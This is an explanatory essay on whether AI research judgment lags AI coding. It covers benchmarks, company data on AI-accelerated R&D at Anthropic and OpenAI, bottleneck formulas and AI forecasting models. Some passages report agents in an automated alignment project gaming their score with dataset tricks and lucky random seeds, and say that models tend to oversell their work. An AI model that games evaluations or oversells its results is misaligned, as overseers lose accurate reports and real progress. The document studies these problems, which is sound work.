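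The software around the model could have caused some of the failures. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding-agent software, and saw nearly all the same mistakes. But by November 2026, developers had released stronger models than either of these, and the team had not yet reported results from the newer models it planned to test.

The evidence on those newer models is mostly anecdotal. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi collects reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra from late November. Users say the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what they want. This fits the idea that training on graded tasks improves coding faster than judgment. However, people who post about a new model aren't a representative sample, and understanding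 a user's request is only one part of research judgment.

### Can models tell which papers will matter?

TastyBench, a small benchmark from late 2025, tries to measure research taste without expert graders. Its creators collected papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models at math, coding and reasoning, and ranked 38 of them by how quickly they gained citations over the next 15 months. A language model reads short descriptions of the papers' core ideas and repeatedly chooses between two of them. The benchmark turns these choices into a ranking and scores the model by that ranking's correlation with the citation ranking.

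Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Longer technical summaries, available for 25 of the papers, helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods, its correlation rose to 0.525, but those sections often discuss results that nobody would know before doing the research.

The benchmark paper concludes only that current models don't have superhuman taste. It has no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are worse than people. Its sample of 38 papers is also too small to detect modest skill, because a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.32 to be unlikely to be chance.

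Scientific Judge and GPT-5.4 did much better when Tong and colleagues asked them which of two papers had more citations. But the papers in each pair clearly differed in citations, and the models could read the abstracts. In TastyBench, models must produce a full ranking of similar papers from a description of each idea, which is closer to the choice a researcher faces before starting a project.

Citation speed, like the citation counts Tong and colleagues used, measures attention rather than taste. A specialized result that saves one laboratory from an expensive mistake may get few citations. TastyBench also drew only from papers with at least 20 citations, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize ideas that won't produce useful results. That ability may be the most valuable part of taste when experiments are expensive.

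Another way to test taste is to compare a model's proposals with what later worked. For example, evaluators could take a model whose training data ended just after researchers published a new defense against attacks on image classifiers, and ask it how to defeat that defense. They would then compare its answer with the attack that later succeeded. This avoids the problem of popularity, but a good proposal that nobody tried would get no credit.

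### What happens on real tasks inside AI companies?

Data from inside AI companies shows how agents perform on work that researchers actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose even faster in proportion on longer ones:

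| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The bottom two rows are rough calculations from OpenAI's percentages. They treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and assume that the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time a task doubles in length. The odds fell by half with each doubling in March and by 37% in October. The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they extend this pattern to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

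The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine popular forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes, using a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. A common way of predicting METR's measure from a model's general benchmark scores gives horizons 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than forecasts predict.

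Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to read this gap. A gap is to be expected partly because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times as fast. The AI 2027 forecasters had recognized that benchmark times and real ones might differ for this reason. Naam acknowledges the difference but thinks it is too small to explain the gap. If the company data reflects specialists' speed and the full factor of ten applies, the horizons after that adjustment are still 3.3 and 4.1 times the companies' figures.

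Using the 80% horizon also makes progress look slower. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months from March to October, while its 80% horizon barely rose. Agents became much better at long tasks but still weren't reliable at short ones. The 50% figure may matter more to a researcher who can quickly check the result and try again, while the 80% figure is a better guide for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

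Researchers also decide which tasks to give the agents, and they may assign harder or vaguer ones as models improve, which would hold success rates down. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Naam points out that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. At METR's rate, that would take roughly two years. His argument therefore depends mainly on whether performance will keep improving more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks, and OpenAI's record is still too short to show whether it will.

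OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These figures compare coding with judgment less neatly than the shadow evaluations do. All three tasks belong to what Kokotajlo and Lifland call experiment implementation, and the one with the most programming has the lowest rate. The tasks probably differ in length and difficulty, so the figures don't prove that agents are worse at coding than at monitoring, but they do show that coding is far from solved inside a leading company, even if models excel at coding tasks with tests.

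### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index offers one measure of progress beyond coding. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to the index's AL4 level, at which Claude takes the lead but people still supervise.

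The 26% is a share of the work, not a success rate or a speedup. Because it covers research and development as a whole, it doesn't show how much judgment Claude exercised. For example, if coding and running experiments made up 60% of the work, Claude could reach 26% by leading 43% of that part and none of the rest.

The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If Claude was just short of the "leads" level on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have brought all of them up to it by August. A measure that counted every level might have shown steadier progress.

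Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. This lets the company rate far more work than people could review, but the raters may share the weaknesses of the model they are rating. A rater that failed to detect the kind of overselling Redwood Research described would rate Claude too highly. Human ratings of a random sample of the same work would show how large this problem is.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, makes the 26% sound less dramatic. It describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Both claims can be true, because a model can lead a quarter of the work under supervision without being able to replace its supervisors. The statement also includes engineers, so Anthropic did not think it had an automated coder.

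Outside evidence is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration uses an index of easily checked tasks. It also reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research there advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. Their account suggests that people were still making most of the research decisions in October, though the staff also expected autonomous work to play a larger part soon.

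### Is the gap widening or closing?

Only a few of these measurements compare earlier models with later ones:

| What was measured | Earlier | Later | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | A timed run |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | OpenAI's internal estimates |
| Work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's models |
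| Designing evaluations | Clearly below the bar, 2025 | Borderline above the bar, late 2026 | METR's researchers |

Only the bottom row tracks research judgment separately from implementation, and we can't use it to determine whether the gap changed, because a tenfold increase in the time horizon and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" have no common unit. Judgment may have improved as fast as coding if the distance between those two verdicts is large, or fallen further behind if a small improvement was enough to change the verdict.

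The gap also looks larger than it is because people grade the two skills differently. Experts grade research, but a program usually grades coding, and it misses many faults that experts would notice. If reviewers like the maintainers in METR's study graded coding benchmarks, coding scores would be lower and the measured gap would shrink.

Even so, the evidence for a substantial gap is fairly strong. In the shadow evaluations, the same agents that completed the engineering failed at designing experiments, interpreting results and changing course. Different grading standards can't fully explain this, because the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the work. Forming hypotheses looks like the part of judgment closest to human level, though only two projects support that. Choosing which problems deserve a laboratory's time remains almost untested.

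The evidence doesn't establish whether the gap between coding and research judgment is widening, steady or closing. Judgment is improving, at least on METR's evaluation-design task, so a forecast that assumes it has stalled would be hard to defend. There is also little evidence that judgment will follow coding at a fixed distance. Newsroom America reports that METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

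Larger shadow evaluations could give a clearer answer. If the true acceptance rate rose from 20% to 50% between two generations of models, researchers would need about 39 papers per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. At $3,000 per paper, running the model would cost at most $117,000 per generation, excluding GPUs. An AI company could easily afford that. It would be harder to find 39 new research teams for each generation who are willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading an AI's attempt at it.

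## Can AI speed up AI research while humans still supply the judgment?

Suppose an AI writes the code for the learning-rate project in an hour, while a person still chooses the schedule, designs the comparison and reads the results. The project ends sooner, but how much sooner depends on how long the person's part takes. If enough projects speed up this way, AI can accelerate its own development before it has good judgment. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

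### How slow steps limit the gain

Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on coding, and suppose AI makes coding *s* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged work now takes 1 − *p* and the coding takes *p*/*s*. The overall speedup is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. In a 20-day project with ten days of coding, *p* is 0.5. A tenfold coding speedup cuts the project to 11 days, which makes it 1.82 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take ten days, so the overall speedup can never exceed 2. After the tenfold speedup, coding takes only one of the 11 days, so a better coding model would add very little.

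If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work, research as a whole can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). That limit is 2 when AI speeds up half the work, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. An AI that also launches runs, watches for crashes and drafts a first interpretation of the results could therefore speed up research more than one that only writes code faster.

### What researchers do with cheap code

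The bottleneck formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. In practice, researchers will use more code when getting it takes almost no effort. For example, they can write a program that tries fifty peak learning rates instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The higher σ is, the more easily one can stand in for the other. In an analysis on METR's site, Kwa (2026) applied this idea to AI researchers who divide their time between coding and everything else. If they divide it in the most productive way, their uplift is

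$$U=\left(p\,s^{\sigma-1}+1-p\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, thinking and meetings included. Setting σ to 0 gives back the bottleneck formula. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches *s* to the power *p*. When coding takes half the time, the results are:

| Elasticity σ | Uplift from tenfold faster coding | Uplift from unlimited coding speed |
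|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 5.50 | No ceiling |

Nobody has measured σ directly for AI research. Kwa found a way to estimate the uplift without knowing it, using Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code is a poor substitute for thought, researchers will spend the time they save on other work, so each remaining hour of coding must produce an enormous amount of code to reach the eightfold total. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more of their day coding, and a smaller hourly speedup is enough. Solving the equations for an eightfold increase gives:

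| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour | Time spent coding afterwards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, although the hourly speedup varies almost fivefold. The eightfold figure is also evidence against a strict bottleneck (σ = 0), in which researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, because any more code would be useless without more thought.

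This reasoning assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old. Kwa points to an early-2025 METR trial in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for each change when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and the uplift at σ = 1 falls to 2.1. Researchers may also use AI to write programs that are too minor to be worth writing by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that these two effects together could reduce the real increase in code to about 2.5 times, and the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone.

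Comparing how much code a company writes with how much work it finishes would help test Rush's objection. Suppose a company wrote three times as much code but finished only 1.3 times as many projects. With σ at 1, Kwa's formula would have predicted about 1.73 times as much output, so much of the extra code must have been worth less than the old code. If code lost value at the same rate at Anthropic, eight times as much code would correspond to an uplift of about 1.6.

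Workers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Claims about productivity can therefore sound larger than they are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what one such claim would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. The post's author thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

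### Experiments need chips as well as code

Even if every researcher worked 2.83 times as fast, Anthropic's research as a whole would speed up by less, because the researchers would still share the same chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is the speed of the staff and *C* is the computing power available. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5, and even a tenfold uplift would raise the pace only 3.5 times.

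The exponents are estimates, and no formula of this kind captures every delay. For example, a three-day training run still takes three days however quickly someone wrote its code, and the whole project has to wait if the next decision depends on the result.

But better code can get more research out of the same chips. An agent can catch a bug before it spoils a long run, or stop a run that is clearly failing. If it makes the training program twice as fast, researchers can run twice as many experiments. Anthropic's models achieved a 52-fold speedup on a small test program, though the NanoGPT results suggest that the gains are much smaller once people have already improved a program thoroughly.

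### Can many experiments replace good choices?

Leike's idea is that many trials could make up for weak taste. Suppose an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an AI's work 2% of the time. The AI can match the success rate of one expert idea by trying 11 of its own, since the chance that all 11 fail is 0.98^11, or about 80%. If coding takes almost no time or money and each test is short, the AI's poor taste hardly matters.

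The compute needed to test ideas depends on the scale of the tests. Testing eleven ideas would take about 36 GPU-hours at the scale Si and colleagues used for their language model, but about 51,000 GPU-hours if each idea needed a three-day run on 64 GPUs. The largest training runs therefore still depend on people choosing well which ideas to try.

A large search also produces many false successes. If 20 of 1,000 ideas work, and a noisy test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, then 16 good ideas and 49 bad ones will pass, so about three-quarters of the apparent discoveries are false. Repeating the 65 winning experiments leaves about 13 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones. This adds only 6.5% to the number of runs, so false successes are manageable as long as independent repetitions can expose them.

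Repeating an experiment can't correct a poor measure of success. If the test rewards a training schedule that helps only small models, every repetition will give the same misleading result. Someone has to decide what to measure before the search begins, and that choice is part of research judgment.

### Agents that ran an alignment project

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this division of labor on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well when its only supervisor is a weaker model. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and analyze the results without following a prescribed procedure. The agents shared findings through a forum and could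 copy one another's code.

The researchers scored methods by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a PGR of 0.5 means the strong model scores 70%.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined agent time. The whole effort cost about $18,000. This doesn't show that agents are better researchers in general, because the people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked far more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112.

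People also supplied much of the judgment. They chose the problem, the PGR measure, the models and the data. In the more successful setup, each agent started with a different assigned research direction. Without those assignments, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. This is unusually direct evidence that a little guidance can make a large search more productive.

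The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem. On math data, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding data, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Neither trick helped the strong model learn from a weak supervisor, so Wen and colleagues kept these datasets out of the main search. Agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and some used this to select random starting points that happened to score well. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

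Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. The earlier large gain was on a model with 4 billion weights. When the team tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly and think richer ways of questioning the model might work better.

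Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. If they are right, good judgment about measurement becomes more valuable when agents can easily search through ideas. That judgment could also save a great deal of labor, because one well-chosen measure can give nine agents days of work.

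### A trial with people in charge

The study of weak-to-strong supervision removed people from the day-to-day work. In most research at AI companies, people and agents work together, so a trial would ideally compare people who have AI with people who don't. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, although the developers believed AI had sped them up. By 2026 this design no longer worked. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was. METR also couldn't reliably time the work of developers who ran several agents at once.

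METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

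The trial supports the claim that a better model can speed up research while a person remains in charge. The figure measures the improvement from one model to another, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger. The benefit could also be smaller on ordinary research, because METR chose the task and a clock measured success, so participants never had to decide what was worth studying. If a 1.8-fold speedup applied to only half of a research job, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speedup of 1.29-fold.

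### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Controlled trials cover a few hours of work, while self-acceleration concerns a whole company over many months. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development, and it published its conclusions on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR more data than any AI company had previously shared with it for this purpose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code staff wrote, spending on agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, although the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld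 a small amount of information altogether.

The main public estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project, who also considered the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

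The estimate varies considerably with the benchmark analysis and with whether it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Infobae also reports a figure that Anthropic published before METR included its newest models.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |
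| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have been about 1.18 without AI's additional contribution.

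People still made the main research decisions, and staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The staff's estimates were much higher than METR's. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict.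 If people were thinking of tasks that make up half their work, a twelvefold speedup on those tasks would make the whole job only 1.85 times as fast.

METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing would stop further progress within the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. The conclusion matters here because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect faster coding to have a limited effect. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check it.

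Anthropic removed more than that analysis from METR's full report of about 100 pages. McCandlish said the company had commercial reasons for the redactions and did not want to show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup at less than 2x. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered that more likely to be too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. Such a small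 difference can change the outcome of a rule with a fixed threshold. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the sceptics dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the index. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a program must be able to score them. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index has this bias. A constant bias would not affect the 1.9 figure, since it would inflate progress equally before and after October 2025. But if Anthropic put more effort into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks after that date, the index could rise faster even if research judgment kept improving at the same pace. However, METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

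The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the change. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year while the industry's rose by 14, and Anthropic's now rises by 19. Anthropic would be improving 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only 1.4 times as fast as the industry did. A company that was catching up could show this pattern without much help from AI.

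The acceleration is harder to explain as one exceptional model, because the newest internal models continue the faster trend. Zvi observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the usual rate of progress. However, outsiders can't check the internal models' scores, which aren't public. Zvi also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their change of view deserves some weight, since they don't seem to have been hoping for this result.

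Some critics attribute the faster progress to spending on computing. Hyperdimensional describes skeptical reactions from researchers including David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. They pointed to the missing evidence, or to Anthropic's spending on computing, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding partly answers the spending objection, because growth in training compute did not accelerate enough to account for the faster progress. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, replies that companies also use huge amounts of computing to run their models, and that this inference compute powers the agents doing the research.

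Ball's point affects why AI speeds up research more than whether it does. An agent that speeds up research does so even if it needs expensive chips to run. But if progress depends on giving each researcher ever more agents, the acceleration may slow once a company can no longer increase its spending at the same rate.

OpenAI's experience suggests that heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee a doubling in the pace of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's November report, states that the agents' daily workload per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day. Yet OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch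 AI estimates for the industry since late 2024.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's rule, losing the staff would slow research by about 24%, and losing the computing power would slow it by about 15%. Agents that made up for either loss would speed up research by roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and the rule is more accurate for changes in how fast staff work than for changes in how many there are. Still, the answers fit a moderate speedup better than a large one.

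The same staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them, while some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents had cut the time researchers needed to test experimental tools from several days to one. It also cautions that OpenAI's measures of research activity don't independently establish faster scientific progress.

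The evidence from the two companies makes some speedup under human direction likely. A doubling at Anthropic is plausible but uncertain, and OpenAI's public figures don't show a comparable speedup.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but he objects to treating every speedup as the start of a process that people can't control. He uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to produce more iron, and railroads carried materials for laying more railroads. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which has never happened as far as Ball knows.

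METR's central claim concerns well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify them, working towards goals that managers and executives have set. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none of strong recursion. The automated alignment project fits his description, because people chose the problem and the measure before the agents began.

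Ball expects that even "weak" recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than any so far, and that it could make AI more dangerous in areas such as cryptography and chemical design. His distinction allows for AI to greatly speed up its own development while humans still supply the judgment, because it mainly concerns who is in control, and a company could double its pace without giving up any control.

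A reasonable reply to Ball is that one kind of recursion can gradually turn into the other. People may begin by specifying each experiment, then specify a month's goal, and eventually ask only for a model that scores higher on a list of benchmarks. They would still be specifying the task, but they would be doing very little of the work. If their share fell to 2%, the bottleneck formula would cap the speedup at 50 times. Chips and training time would probably keep the actual speedup well below that, but human judgment would no longer be the main limit.

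Formal control may also mean little if people can't keep up. A researcher who directs one agent can read its code and question its conclusions, but someone directing sixteen may have time only for their summaries. Those are a poor basis for approval because the models tend to oversell their work. Ball insists that people should remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact". Whether they do depends on how often they reject or redirect the agents' work, which neither the index nor a count of merged code measures.

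## How long after automated coding would automated research judgment arrive?

The AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI progress, has separate milestones for coding and research taste. The AI Futures Project divides the future into three stages: the first ends with the automated coder, the second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, and in the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The project uses "research taste" broadly enough to cover most of research judgment, so the length of the second stage is the gap between automated coding and automated judgment.

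### How better taste speeds up progress

The simulation tracks AI ability with a quantity called effective compute:

$$E = C_{train}\times S$$

*C_train* is the computing power a company uses for training, and *S* is its software efficiency, or how much it gets out of that computing power compared with present-day methods. If a company doubles its training compute and finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

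AI research taste rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$s = a\log_2 E + c,\qquad T = 3.70^{\,s/3.1}$$

Here *s* is the AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher, *a* is the number of standard deviations it gains each time effective compute doubles, and *c* sets its starting level. *T* is the average value of the experiments an AI at that level would choose, where the median researcher's average is 1. The forecasters assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.70 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value by about 1.53.

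Taste is useful only if the company can run experiments. Their number and speed, called experiment throughput, depend on coding labor and computing power:

$$X=\left(\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad K=C_{exp}^{\,0.65},\quad L=L_{code}^{\,0.5}$$

*C_exp* is the computing power available for experiments and *L_code* is the amount of coding labor, both scaled to equal 1 today. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders in parallel count as only ten times as much labor. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much throughput depends on computing power. The central estimate of *ρ* is −0.155. Because it is negative, extra coding can't fully make up for a shortage of chips.

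Multiplying taste by throughput gives research effort, *R*, which improves the software:

$$R=T\times X,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=S^{\,1-\beta}R$$

The left side of the second equation is how fast software efficiency improves. Dividing both sides by *S* shows that the percentage growth in efficiency is proportional to *R*/*S*^β, so *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. When *β* is 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the percentage growth from a given effort by about 20%. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI taste and completes the loop.

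A company's *T* is an average over its staff. When an AI has better taste than some of the researchers, the simulation substitutes the AI's taste for theirs. An AI with median taste replaces the taste of only the lower half of the staff, which raises the company's average by about 12%. The average rises much faster once the AI has better taste than nearly everyone.

### A worked example

The project's median settings correspond to a *β* of 0.315 and a taste slope, *m*, of 0.248. The slope is the number of times AI taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. It equals about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of compute.

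Suppose an automated coder has the taste of a median researcher, and the company's best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile. To match that researcher, the AI's choices have to become 3.70 times as valuable, which is 1.89 doublings. Dividing 1.89 by 0.248 gives 7.6, so effective compute has to double 7.6 times, or grow about 200-fold.

The time this takes depends on how fast computing power and software improve. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute triples every year and that software efficiency did too before the company automated its coding. If automated coding then doubles experiment throughput, and research effort with it, software efficiency grows ninefold a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold a year and reaches the 200-fold mark after about 1.6 years.

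This assumes a constant pace, which is close to what the equations give. Software efficiency rises about 34-fold over the interval, so by the end each unit of effort brings only a third as much percentage growth as at the start. The company's average taste roughly triples over the same interval, which offsets the decline.

### What makes the interval longer or shorter

The result depends strongly on how much taste the automated coder already has. With the same growth rates:

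| Taste when coding is automated | Further growth in effective compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 1,100-fold | 2.1 years |
| Median researcher | 200-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1 standard deviation above | 36-fold | 1.1 years |
| 2 standard deviations above | 6.5-fold | 0.6 years |

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least a median researcher's taste. The automated coder milestone is less demanding, so AI could reach it with less taste. In December 2025, Kokotajlo checked what his own settings implied. AI would reach a median researcher's taste in about May 2030, when it would also be making coding about ten times as fast, which sounded right to him.

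The slope matters just as much. If taste improved twice as fast with effective compute, the AI in the worked example would need only 14 times as much effective compute instead of 200 times as much. Nobody has measured the slope directly. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, and research taste may not improve at a similar pace.

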